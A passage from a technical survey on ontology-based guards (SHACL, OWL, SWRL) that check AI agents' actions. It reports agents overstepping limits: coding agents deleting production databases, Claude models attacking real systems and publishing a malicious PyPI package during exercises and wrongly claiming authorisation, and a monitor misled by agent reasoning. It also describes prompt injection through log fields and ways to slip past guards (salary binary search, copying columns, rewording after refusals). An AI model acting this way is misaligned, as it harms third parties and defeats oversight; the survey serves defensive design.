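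Baader and colleagues solve the problem with ordinary reasoning. For a single action, they build an ontology with two copies of every class and property, one for before the action and one for after it. A reasoner then tests whether the statement could be false in the second copy. Depending on the logic, the problem ranges from PSpace-complete (solvable with polynomial memory) to coNExpTime-complete for a logic with both counting and inverse properties.

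These results depend on two restrictions. First, effects must be simple facts, such as "Kim is a manager". If an effect can be a complex description, such as "the refund has some approver who is a manager", the problem can become undecidable. Second, definitions must not be circular. For example, an ontology might define a dog as something with a dog as a parent. If Rex is a dog, even an action that only turns another animal into a cat then leaves it uncertain whether Rex is still a dog.

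The effects cannot include arithmetic either, so this method cannot predict that a payment raises a customer's total by 450 dollars.

Encoding an action's indirect effects takes extra work. If every manager is an employee and the company dismisses Kim, Kim must also stop being a manager, but the dismissal tool changes only the employment record. *Reasoning about actions with EL ontologies with temporal answer sets* (2021) treats the ontology's axioms as conditions that must hold after every action. Some researchers add causal laws that produce the indirect changes.

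As *Description Logic Knowledge and Action Bases* (2014) points out, both executability and projection start from a given sequence of actions. They can confirm that *transfer* and *pay* together defeat the approval rule, but someone has to suggest that combination. Once an engineer knows about it, a simple fix is to use the log, with a guard that records everyone who has ever requested the refund and requires an approver who is not among them.

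### Whether an update breaks a constraint

Ahmetaj, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2025), in *SHACL Validation under Graph Updates (Extended Paper)*, apply a similar idea to SHACL. Instead of predicting the new graph, they rewrite the shapes so that checking the old graph gives the same result as checking the new one. The replacements are simple:

| Update | Replacement in the shapes |
|---|---|
| Add the members of C to class B | B becomes B ∨ C |
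| Remove the members of C from class B | B becomes B ∧ ¬C |
| Add the triples E to property p | p becomes p ∪ E |
| Remove the triples E from property p | p becomes p \ E |

Suppose an agent in the personnel department is about to remove Kim from the class of managers. A guard can test the change beforehand by replacing "is a manager" in the refund shape with "is a manager and is not Kim" and checking the current graph against the new shape. If the graph fails, the change would leave some refund without a valid approver. SHACL has no operator for the last row of the table, so a guard would have to apply deletions of that kind to a copy of the graph and check the copy.

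In this case the warning comes from a flaw in the shape. A refund that Kim properly approved in March should not become invalid because Kim changes jobs in May. Anim and colleagues' ontology records each job as a separate node with a start and an end date. A SPARQL rule can then test whether Kim was a manager on the day of the approval.

Ahmetaj and colleagues also study whether an update keeps *every* valid graph valid. If each of an agent's tools has this property, no sequence of calls can turn a valid graph into an invalid one. In one of their examples, a hospital discharges a patient and removes from the class of physicians anyone who treated only that patient. The update leaves the old treatment records in place, so a former physician is still listed as treating a discharged patient, which the shapes forbid. Deleting those records as well makes the update safe.

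The general problem is undecidable. It becomes coNExpTime-complete if the shapes and updates do not use sequence paths, repeated paths, *sh:equals*, *sh:disjoint* or *sh:closed*. The refund policy uses both *sh:disjoint* and *sh:closed*, so the coNExpTime result does not cover it.

A program may still succeed in a particular case. Ahmetaj and colleagues tested a prototype on random shapes and updates, using features known to be difficult. With 10 shapes and up to 200 update actions, the time grew linearly with the number of actions, and the theorem prover reached no answer in 16 percent of cases. With 20 actions and 10 to 70 shapes, the time grew exponentially with the number of shapes, and the prover reached no answer in 8 percent. A designer can treat an update as unsafe when the prover reaches no answer. The prototype handles only updates that add or remove properties, and random shapes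 may differ a good deal from a company's policy.

Even a proof that every tool is safe in this sense would not rule out the transfer to Lee. The graph is valid after the transfer because the shape compares the approver only with the current requester.

### Rules about every possible future

Some rules have no end date. For example, a customer who opts out of marketing must never receive a marketing email again. Temporal description logics add operators such as "always" and "eventually" to an ontology language, so a reasoner could test whether two such rules will ever conflict, whatever happens.

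These logics easily become undecidable. One cause is a relation that never changes, such as the one between a refund and its order. Time then acts as one direction of a grid and the fixed relation as the other, which is enough to encode the tiling puzzle. *A Cookbook for Temporal Conceptual Data Modelling with Description Logics* (2012) reviews several restrictions that make reasoning decidable again:

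| Restriction | Complexity |
|---|---|
| No fixed relations and no temporal operators on relations | ExpSpace-complete |
| Only operators that do not distinguish past, present and future | 2ExpTime-complete |
| Temporal operators only on whole axioms, with fixed relations allowed | 2ExpTime-complete |

The *Cookbook* itself keeps fixed relations and switches to DL-Lite, a much weaker family of ontology languages.

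An agent's session ends at some point, but limiting reasoning to finite time helps only in some cases. For some of the logics in *Non-Rigid Designators in Modal and Temporal Free Description Logics (Extended Version)* (2024), reasoning is undecidable over infinite time but decidable over finite time, provided that new individuals can appear. Even then, the problem is "Ackermann-hard", meaning the worst-case time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. If the set of individuals stays the same, the problem is undecidable even over finite time.

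A guard can enforce the marketing rule without any of this, by looking for an opt-out record before each email.

### Log or model

A guard can therefore check a rule from a log if the rule depends only on past actions and the one under review. It needs a model of effects if the rule concerns a situation that does not exist yet:

| Rule | What the check needs | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order before refunding it | log | core SHACL |
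| At most 2,000 dollars per customer in 24 hours | log and clock | SHACL with SPARQL |
| Notify the customer within 12 hours | log, clock and timer | SPARQL |
| A staff change must not invalidate a pending refund | effects of this change | rewritten shapes, or a check on a copy |
| No sequence of calls may pay an unapproved refund | effects of every tool | proof for each tool, where one can be found |

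The last two rows assume that someone can write down what a tool changes. That is realistic for a refund function with four arguments. A tool that runs any command on a computer, or clicks on any button in a browser, has no short list of effects. For an agent with such tools, a company can check the log and limit what the tools can reach, but it cannot prove much about what a sequence of calls will do.

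## Experiments with prototype guards for AI agents

A database query tool is harder to write rules for than a refund function, because a language model can write an unlimited number of different queries. But every query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases, has parts that a program can identify, and an engineer can write rules about those parts. *ARGOS* (Pathirage, Seneviratne and McGuinness, 2025) presents an OWL-based guard designed this way.

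### From a query to a graph

Before the agent starts work, an administrator describes the database in an ontology, with one named individual for each table and each column. The administrator also writes policies, each of which names an agent, a table or column, an action (reading or modifying) and a *scope*. Reading has two scopes, *viewing* and *processing*. A query views a column if the column appears in the result, and processes it if it uses the column without returning it, for instance to filter or group.

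Pathirage and colleagues illustrate the difference with a query about salaries:

```
SELECT name, SUM(salary)
FROM employees
WHERE dept_id > 10;
```

The query returns names and a salary total for departments numbered above 10. It views *name* and *salary* but only processes *dept_id*. With separate permissions for viewing and processing, a company could let an agent filter by department without letting it show anyone's department. An ordinary read permission on a column allows both.

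When the model writes a query, the guard handles it in four steps:

1. A parser breaks the query into a tree, with a node for the statement, each clause, and each mention of a table or column.
2. A program turns the tree into a graph. It labels the statement as a read, links it to the agent, and labels the SELECT clause "view" and the WHERE clause "process". Each mention takes the scope of its clause.
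3. The program links each mention to the table or column it refers to in the description of the database.
4. Pellet, an OWL reasoner, applies seven SWRL rules, which mark any mention that violates a policy.

In simplified form, the rule about viewing a column looks like this:

```
policy p prohibits agent a from viewing column c
∧ statement s is a read by agent a
∧ s contains a mention m of column c
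∧ m has the scope "view"
∧ m is not inside a function
→ Violated(m) ∧ relatedPolicy(m, p)
```

The guard can report which column violated which policy, so the model can drop that column instead of giving up on the question. SWRL is undecidable in general, but this isn't a problem here because the rules apply only to policies, columns and parts of queries that already have names.

### Testing the seven rules

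To evaluate the design, Pathirage and colleagues wrote 25 competency questions, questions that an ontology should be able to answer. Five were about the database description, twelve about policies and eight about queries, and the ontology answered all of them. A scanner for common modelling mistakes found no critical errors. Pathirage and colleagues report no attack tests or response times, although they conclude that the framework ensures "policy compliance for any incoming query".

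They do print all seven rules, so a reader can work out what the rules would do. The working code may differ from the paper, but the printed versions have several problems:

| Rule | Purpose | Problem as printed |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | stop changes to a table | no rule covers changes to a single column |
| R2 | stop processing of a table | also applies to bans on viewing |
| R3 | stop viewing of a table | adds nothing to R2 |
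| R4 | stop processing of a column | also blocks viewing, apparently on purpose |
| R5 | stop viewing of a column | exempts columns inside functions |
| R6 | limit which rows a query may process | applies only to limits on viewing |
| R7 | limit which rows a query may view | none, but other software must add the limit to the query |

Suppose an agent may use the employee table to find out which department handled an order, but must not show anything from that table. The company writes a ban on viewing it. R2 should apply only to bans on processing, but it lacks the condition that would restrict it, so it also matches the viewing ban and marks every mention of the table. As a result, the agent can't use the table at all, which causes needless refusals. Adding that one condition would fix the mistake.

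The mistake in R6 lets the agent do more than its policy allows. If a policy lets the agent process only the rows for its own region, neither R6 nor R7 matches the policy. The other software then receives no instruction to add the limit, so the agent can count customers in every region.

R5 presumably exempts functions so that an agent can report totals without showing individual values. The exemption covers *SUM(salary)*, even though Pathirage and colleagues describe that column as viewed. Many databases would reject the salary query as printed because it mixes individual names with a total. The usual fix is to add GROUP BY name. Each total then covers everyone with the same name, which is often one person, so the result is largely a list of individual salaries.

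A guard could require every total to cover at least ten people. The rules don't check the rows, so the query itself would have to include that condition. Even then, an agent could request a department's total with and without Kim and subtract to get Kim's figure.

Filtering can reveal a salary too. An agent that may filter by salary but not view it can ask for the names of employees who earn more than 65,535 dollars and look for Kim in the result. Each further query can halve the remaining range, so 17 queries are enough to find any salary below 131,072 dollars to the nearest dollar. Fixing R5 would not help, because the policy allows filtering and every one of these queries complies with it. The company would also have to ban processing of the column, a ban that R4 can enforce.

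The column rules also apply only to reads. An agent that may modify the employee table can copy every salary into a notes column and then read the notes. The copying counts as a modification, and no rule forbids the agent from reading notes. As with the transfer of a refund request to Lee, each step is allowed, but together the steps defeat the policy.

A more basic weakness is that all seven rules depend on the links from step 3. If someone renamed a column this morning and the program can't link the new name, no rule applies to it. A query that begins with SELECT * requests every column without naming any, so the program has to replace the asterisk with the column names first. SWRL has no negation as failure, so it cannot detect that a link is missing. A SHACL check before step 4 can:

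```
ex:ColumnMentionShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:ColumnRef ;
  sh:property [ sh:path ex:referencesToColumn ;
                sh:minCount 1 ;
                sh:class ex:Column ] .
```

ARGOS is vulnerable to missing links because its reasoner works only with prohibitions. An administrator can write permissions, but the system converts them into prohibitions on everything else. A column added after the conversion has no prohibition until the conversion runs again. If ARGOS refused by default, a missing link would block a legitimate query instead of exposing data.

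The guard may not need an ontology. Each rule matches a fixed pattern of links, which an ordinary database query could also find. *Schema-First Retrieval* (2026) describes a gate that works without OWL or SWRL. It parses model-written SQL and rejects any query that mentions a table outside the user's permissions. If the user may see only some rows, the gate adds a condition that limits the query to those rows.

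An ontology would be more useful for policies about kinds of data. For example, a ban on viewing personal information could automatically cover a new column of home addresses once someone classified it as personal. Pathirage and colleagues mention this as an advantage of their approach, but each rule printed in their paper requires the policy to refer to a particular table or column. The rules would need an extra condition that checks how the data is classified.

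### Agent-Lock, a guard without an ontology

In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington (2026) tested a guard called Agent-Lock that uses simple logic rules in Python. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. The test agent, based on GPT-4, read log entries and could isolate a computer or block an address in response. Attackers can exploit such an agent because they control some of the text in the logs. For example, a website visitor can put an instruction such as "whitelist my address" in the field that normally names the browser, and the agent may follow it.

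Agent-Lock makes the agent describe each action in a fixed format that includes the target, the evidence and the source of the evidence. Its rules then compare the description with the company's records. One rule protects *Tier-0* machines, which the rest of the network depends on, such as the servers that log people in:

BLOCK ← disruptive(action) ∧ tier(target) = 0

Another rule blocks actions whose evidence comes from a source with a low trust score, such as a log field that outsiders can write.

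Addington created 50 synthetic cases by adding invented log data to recorded network traffic. Twenty were real threats, 15 were harmless oddities, ten contained injected instructions, and five were forged logs that blamed the company's own machines. Each case ran five times:

| Result | No guard | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action against a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
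| Wrong or destructive action, harmless oddities | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong or destructive action, injections and forged logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Valid actions refused | not applicable | not applicable | 6% |

Checking the format made little difference, because a harmful request can be well formed. A SHACL shape that only checks whether a call has all its required fields has the same limitation. The full set of rules added 54 milliseconds on average, or 1 to 3 percent of the two to five seconds GPT-4 took to respond.

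Addington also proves that no action can disrupt a Tier-0 machine, given three assumptions:

- The records classify every Tier-0 machine correctly.
- The tools have no effects beyond the ones in the guard's model.
- An attacker can forge at most one log entry per decision and cannot change the guard or the asset records.

The Tier-0 rule depends only on the action, its target and the asset records, so nothing in a log, including entries forged by an attacker, can change its verdict.

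The assumption that the records are correct matters much more. Agent-Lock sensibly treats an unknown machine as Tier-0, but it updates its asset records once an hour and can keep a cached copy for another hour. A known machine that becomes critical at nine o'clock could therefore remain unprotected until almost eleven.

The assumption about effects can fail if isolating an ordinary machine cuts off a critical one. Agent-Lock's design includes a check for this, as well as limits on sequences of actions, but Addington tested only the rules for individual actions.

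The paper's sample code also covers less than its proof. Disruptive actions in the proof include revoking a user's access and changing access lists, but the sample Tier-0 rule covers only shutting down and isolating machines. The sample trust rule reads the source of the evidence from the agent's own description, so a hijacked agent could name a more trusted source. The guard should look up the log entry and determine the source itself.

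Zero violations is encouraging, but the test was small. If the 15 harmless oddities were a random sample of such cases, a guard with a true violation rate of 18 percent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of handling all 15 correctly. Repeating the same cases five times adds little evidence about new ones. The suite also didn't test attackers who study the rules and adapt to them.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Fifteen cases with five runs each make 75 runs, but no whole number of those runs rounds to 10, 14, 18 or 22 percent. In a separate test without the trust rule, eight of the ten injections succeeded, but with no guard, the agent took a harmful action in only 22 percent of the injection and forgery cases. Removing one rule from a guard should not make the agent more vulnerable than removing the whole guard, so the two tests probably measured different things.

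Agent-Lock's main rule would be easy to write in SHACL or OWL. Its limit of three medium-risk actions per minute would need a log and a clock, as the refund cap does. The experiment therefore supports checking actions against reliable records but provides no evidence about which language to write the rules in.

### SHACL and SWRL in robotics

Some robotics researchers have applied ontology languages to planned actions. In *Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action*, De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman (2025) turned camera images into graphs that record, for instance, that a robot is inside a restricted zone. They then checked the graphs with 14 SHACL shapes about positions, speeds and related conditions. The data came from about 25,000 annotated images, and the checks averaged 10 milliseconds or less.

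The route planner used the results to penalize routes near restricted zones. The smallest distance from a zone rose from 4.2 to 4.8 pixels, and planning time rose from 1,050 to 1,080 milliseconds. The violation rate stayed at 11.8 percent. De Gasperis and colleagues explain that they evaluated both planners on the same sets of routes, and that small changes in distance do not affect the violations SHACL detects. A penalty only discourages a route, whereas a guard would have to reject any route that failed the check.

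In *Bridging Bots*, Martorana, Urgese and colleagues (2025) asked five models to plan how a robot should tidy a kitchen and to write the plan as a graph. They used SHACL shapes to check whether each graph had the required structure, and ran every setup ten times. Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's o1 did best, though their results varied between runs. GPT-4.1 nano scored below 30 percent on most measures of how well its graphs followed the ontology, and some combinations of model and method produced no valid graphs.

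A guard avoids such errors if its own software writes the graph. The shapes in this experiment checked only the form of a plan, so a well-formed plan to put a plastic bowl in a hot oven could pass.

*A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026) uses SWRL to infer what an underwater vehicle can do. One rule states that a vehicle can plan a path if it can determine its position and has a path-planning program on board. Language models use these inferred abilities to plan missions. The rules describe only what a vehicle is able to do, which may include entering an area that its operator has forbidden.

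In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) propose compiling an ontology into the tools an agent calls. This would put the constraints inside the tools instead of in a separate guard.

### What a decisive comparison would need

A fair test would give several guards the same policy, company records and proposed actions. One guard could use OWL or SHACL, another could use ordinary code, and a third could use a language model to judge the actions.

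*VIGIL* (2026) is a model for part of this design. It compares a guard with two other guards and a language-model judge on recordings of real agents, each labeled to show whether the agent broke its specification. It counts any alarm on a harmless recording as a false alarm and also measures the delay.

Recordings can't show what an agent does after a refusal, so the test should also include live runs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested two agents, each in 120 malicious and 120 harmless runs. Without a guard, the agents caused unauthorised effects in 52 and 58 of the malicious runs. Harmless runs are needed because a guard that blocked everything would do very well on the malicious runs alone. In the harmless runs, the guard reduced the number of tasks completed from 104 to 100 for one agent and from 110 to 106 for the other.

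Agents can often find a permitted alternative after a refusal. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that a runtime checker reduced the violation rate from 77 percent to zero in simulation, and that 80.5 percent of the refused episodes still ended in a compliant delivery. Explanations like those in ARGOS might raise this share. An experiment could test this by giving some agents the explanation and others only a refusal.

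The guards should also enforce their verdicts in the same way. *AgentLTL* (2026) applies one set of constraints under three settings. In one, the agent runs freely and the program scores it afterwards. In another, the program blocks a forbidden call with a warning but lets the agent repeat it. In the strictest, the program ends the run after three violations of the same constraint. If an OWL guard used the strictest setting and a Python guard only gave warnings, comparing them would reveal little about OWL.

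For database queries, a large collection of test cases already exists. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, combined questions about 53 databases with job roles to produce 21,502 cases. Each role has a set of permissions, and a parser works out which permissions the reference query for each question needs. The correct decision is "allow" if the role has all of them:

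needed(reference query) ⊆ granted(role)

The labels would need changes before they could test a guard, because they apply to the question, while a guard judges the query that the model writes. On one of the three benchmarks, GPT-5 mini committed an average of 194 violations over 1,534 questions. In about 126 of these, the model should have declined to answer but wrote a query that used only permitted columns. A guard that allowed those queries would be following the policy.

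Because a parser produced the labels, a guard built on the same parser would agree with them almost perfectly. An ontology guard could match that score but hardly beat it. The labels also treat viewing and filtering alike, so ARGOS would lose points for making the distinction it was designed to make. Fei and Yang deliberately leave out inference, such as working out a forbidden salary from an hourly wage and the number of hours worked. People would have to write and label those cases by hand.

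A language-model judge is a useful baseline for this task. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) had one model write SQL and another judge it against the policy. Without examples in the prompt, the judges scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on F1, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that were refused. On the harder dataset, GPT-4o mini refused 95 percent of forbidden requests, but more than a fifth of its refusals were wrong. These models are now old, so a new comparison should use current ones.

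A test needs about 300 independent attacks without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a guard fails in fewer than 1 percent of attacks. People who did not write the rules should design the attacks, and they should be able to read the rules and adapt the attacks to them.

The test should also change the policy and the database while the agents are working. An engineer could add a column of home addresses, rename a table and create a new grade of manager. The researchers would then record how long each guard's maintainers took to update it, and how many forbidden queries ran in the meantime. If the ontology guard protected the new addresses as soon as someone classified them as personal, while the guard written in ordinary code needed changes in several places, the company would have a good reason to use an ontology. If both needed the same amount of work, the simpler guard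 would be the better choice.

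## Incidents in which the recorded facts were wrong

Suppose Kim stepped down as a manager last week, but the graph still lists Kim as one. The guard receives the 800-dollar refund with Kim's approval. The shape is correct and every triple it needs is present, so the guard allows a payment that the company's policy forbids. Refusing by default doesn't prevent this error, because it only protects the company when facts are missing, and here a recorded fact is false.

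A guard never examines an action itself. It examines a description d(a) of the action a, and allows the action if

d(a) ⊨ S

where S is the set of shapes. The policy is about a, so the check gives the right answer only if the description is true and includes everything that matters to the policy. That can fail for four reasons:

| Cause | Example with refunds |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | The software confuses a bakery called St Luke's with the hospital of that name, so the bakery gets the hospitals' exemption |
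| Stale record | The staff directory still lists Kim as a manager |
| Omitted effect | The refund function also restores the gift card that paid for the order, so a refund of 450 dollars costs the company 900 |
| Description by the agent | Late refunds are only for faulty goods, and the agent enters "faulty" because the customer's email says so |

A shape can detect some of these errors if the company keeps the same fact in two places. For example, it could require both the billing system and the customer directory to list St Luke's as a hospital. The check won't catch an error that one system copied from the other.

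The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets the supplier of a tool label it as read-only or destructive. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes all these labels as hints, which software must not trust unless they come from a trusted server. An unlabelled tool counts as destructive by default, so a missing label leads to caution. But if a supplier wrongly labels a refund tool as read-only, the tool passes any rule that lets agents use read-only tools freely.

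### A deleted website and a deleted database

Fortune (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website while updating another one with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He managed the servers with Terraform, a program that keeps a *state file* listing the equipment it controls. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, explains that the agent replaced the current state file with an older one. It then ran the command that destroys what Terraform controls, which removed the site's network, its services and a database with years of course data.

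A rule that let the agent delete only equipment listed in the state file would have allowed it to delete the live site, because the old file listed that site. If the state file's versions were numbered, as the refund log's entries are, a guard could detect the old file and block the deletion.

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the environment for trying out changes. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation of its own past actions is weak evidence, but the mistake is plausible. The call identified a storage volume but not its environment. If a guard had asked the agent for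 the environment, the agent would probably have answered "staging". To get the correct environment, the guard would have needed to look up the volume in the hosting company's records.

Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the deletion also cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable, though nothing in the call indicated this effect. Railway later recovered the data. An ontology could include a general rule that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, which would let a reasoner add this effect to the description of every such call. But somebody has to know about the effect and write the rule. Railway's remedy was to delay every deletion by 48 hours so that customers can undo it, which works even if nobody has described the call correctly.

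### A test environment open to the internet

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a secret piece of information on a machine in a fictional scenario. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew this, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). No prompt stated which machines the model was allowed to attack.

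In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company with a nearly identical name for its fictional target. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Describing that action as "upload one file to one server" would have been true but would have omitted the 15 systems.

Anthropic reports no ontology-based guard in these exercises, so how one would have performed is a hypothetical question. Suppose a guard had enforced the rule that a model may contact only machines inside the test environment:

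```
ex:InsideTestShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetNode ex:currentAction ;
  sh:property [ sh:path ex:contacts ;
                sh:minCount 1 ;
                sh:class ex:TestMachine ] .
```

Whether the guard allows the action depends on how its software identifies test machines. It could rely on the stated lack of internet access, which would mean that any machine that responds is part of the test environment. In OWL, an engineer would write this as a range axiom for *contacts*. The reasoner would then infer that the real company's server is a test machine, just as it inferred that the trainee who approved a refund was a manager, and the guard would allow the action. Because the axiom classifies every contacted machine as a test machine, the rule can never block a contact.

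The software could instead use an independent network check. A program that the agent cannot influence compares the address of each connection with a list of the machines that the partner set up. The real company and PyPI are not on the list, so they get no label and the guard refuses:

| Machine contacted | Labels from the stated setting | Labels from the network check |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise's own target | allow | allow |
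| The real company with a similar name | allow | refuse |
| PyPI | allow | refuse |

The shape is the same in both columns. The network check also removes the need to predict who will install a package, because the guard blocks the upload based on its destination.

The check has to use addresses, because names caused one of the mistakes. It also has to run at the outer edge of the network, because a connection can pass through a permitted machine on its way out. The list itself can also be wrong. If the partner mistyped an address, the guard would allow an attack on whoever owned that address.

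A simpler test is to try to reach a public website from inside the environment before the exercise starts. If the attempt succeeds, the statement "no internet access" is false and the exercise should not begin. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The two phrasings differ much as a SHACL constraint differs from an OWL range axiom. A model that reaches the internet has broken the instruction, but it can take the claim as evidence that what it reached is not the internet.

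### The agent's account of its own actions

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that the systems they reached were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the session. The copies judged that 79 percent of these results probably came from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly identified only about 1 percent as signs of the real internet. A guard that uses a language model to label actions should therefore use a separate copy that sees the evidence without the agent's history.

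Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. When researchers paused the session and asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that it had no permission. A guard that asked the agent to fill in an *authorised* property could therefore get either value, depending on how it worded the question.

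The agent's account can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested an existing monitor, based on another language model, on the records of the incidents. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it could not. The reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor accepted this.

However, hiding the agent's reasoning is not always better. In a third incident, an internal research model eventually noticed that it had harmed a real system and wrote this down. Without that admission, the monitor would probably have missed the incident. A sensible compromise is to let the agent's statements count against an action but never in its favour. The guard can refuse an action if the agent writes that a machine is real, but if the agent writes that the machine is simulated, the guard ignores the statement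 and checks the address. An attacker who controls the agent's words could then cause needless refusals but could not use those words to get an action permitted.

The experiments also suggest a reason to keep the rule outside the model. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 session with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. A guard applies its rule to every action, so its effect does not fade over successive turns.

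Even correct information did not always change what the model did. At one point in the session, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route. A guard applying the same fact refuses the action whether or not the model is convinced.

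### Commands that run programs

Many agents have a tool that can run any program. The guard can accurately describe a call to this tool as "run cleanup.py", but that description gives almost no information about what the program will do, which is what the policy covers.

No general procedure can work this out. *Rice's theorem*, from Henry Gordon Rice's doctoral dissertation of 1951, states that every non-trivial property of programs' behaviour is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Issuing a refund is an example. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will issue one. An engineer could take any program Q that has no access to the refund function and add a line after it:

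```
run Q
refund(order5521, 800)
```

The combined program issues a refund only if Q finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure solves it for every program.

The theorem still allows a checker to be right about particular programs. A guard can also refuse every program its checker cannot prove safe, but with arbitrary code it would probably refuse a lot of ordinary work. Programs also read files and web pages while they run, so their behaviour can depend on data that does not exist yet when the guard checks the code.

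One practical alternative is to restrict the commands. Core SHACL can limit the agent to a fixed list:

```
sh:property [ sh:path ex:command ;
              sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxCount 1 ;
              sh:in ( "list-orders" "show-order" ) ] .
```

This is safe only if someone has checked what each command does, including whether it can start other programs. The agent also loses the flexibility of a general tool.

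The other option is to contain the effects of the agent's code. The agent may run any code on an isolated machine with no internet connection and no access to customer accounts. The refund function stays outside that machine, behind its own guard. The company then no longer has to predict what each program will do, but it does have to make sure that the machine is isolated, which an engineer can test before the agent starts. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

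### Words that need judgement

Suppose the policy forbids the agent to send sensitive messages outside the company. The constraint is easy to write:

```
sh:not [ sh:class ex:SensitiveMessage ]
```

It is much harder to decide which messages belong to that class. The company could define a sensitive message as one that contains a card number, a home address or a medical record, and a reasoner could apply the definition. This would cover many cases, but whether a message is sensitive depends on who receives it and what they already know. A delivery notice for prenatal vitamins can reveal a pregnancy without containing a medical record, and a home address that a courier needs could endanger the customer if it reached a violent former partner.

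"Harm" is even harder, because in Anthropic's exercises the assignment was to break into one machine, and using the same techniques to break into another harmed a real company.

A classifier or a person can label a message as sensitive, and the constraint can then use that label like any other fact. This is a reasonable way to build a guard. Even "manager" is a label that somebody in the personnel department assigned. But the proof then covers only messages *labelled* sensitive, so the agent could still send a sensitive message that was mislabelled. Addington's proof about Agent-Lock likewise holds only if the records classify the critical machines correctly.

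If a classifier misses a share m of sensitive messages, the constraint lets the same share through, however carefully someone has written it. With m = 2 percent and 500 sensitive messages a month, about ten get past this rule. An agent that rewords a message after each refusal does better. If its attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of k versions gets through would be

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

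which passes one half at 35 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk is realistic. In a small number of replays, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying a similar action, although the classifier usually blocked that too.

That classifier is part of Claude Code's auto mode and judges proposed actions before they run. It was not active during the exercises, so Anthropic tested it on the records afterwards. It would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 percent of Opus 4.7's and 7 percent of the internal research model's. These are shares of all actions, harmful or not, so they do not measure its accuracy. Anthropic suggests that the 7 percent figure was low because the session looked like an ordinary exercise and the classifier had instructions not to block those.

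Another set of classifiers, for cyberattacks in general, would have blocked all three incidents. But it also flagged many actions the models took before they reached the internet, so it would have stopped the exercises too. The address check avoids this problem because it tests an action's destination rather than how dangerous the action looks.

People make mistakes with labels too. Grigorev did not stop the command that destroyed the website, believing it would remove only newly created duplicates. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer.

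A company can at least record who supplied each label and when, and use SHACL to require that it was someone other than the agent. That person also needs evidence from outside the record in question. A reviewer who sees a machine's address and registered owner might notice that it belongs to a real company, but will probably approve a request that contains only "target: test machine".

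## Studies of people and language models writing constraints

Even with accurate records, a guard enforces only the constraints as written. The refund policy is a single English sentence, but its first SHACL version rejected a refund approved by both Kim and a trainee, even though the policy allows it. Researchers have tested how well people read OWL and how well language models write SHACL and similar languages.

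### How people read OWL

Rector and colleagues taught OWL to beginners, and their paper *OWL Pizzas* (2004) lists common errors and paraphrases OWL expressions in English. A paraphrase can help with the keyword *only*, for example. Saying in English that a refund was "approved only by managers" suggests that somebody approved it, but `approvedBy only Manager` in OWL means that the refund has no approver who is not a manager, so it is also true of a refund with no approver.

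The effect of misreading a rule that every approver must be a manager depends on the guard. In SHACL, an author who writes *sh:class ex:Manager* and thinks *sh:minCount 1* is unnecessary lets the agent pay an 800-dollar refund with no approval. A guard that requires proof from an OWL reasoner refuses the refund even when Kim has approved it, because the reasoner cannot rule out another approver who is missing from the records.

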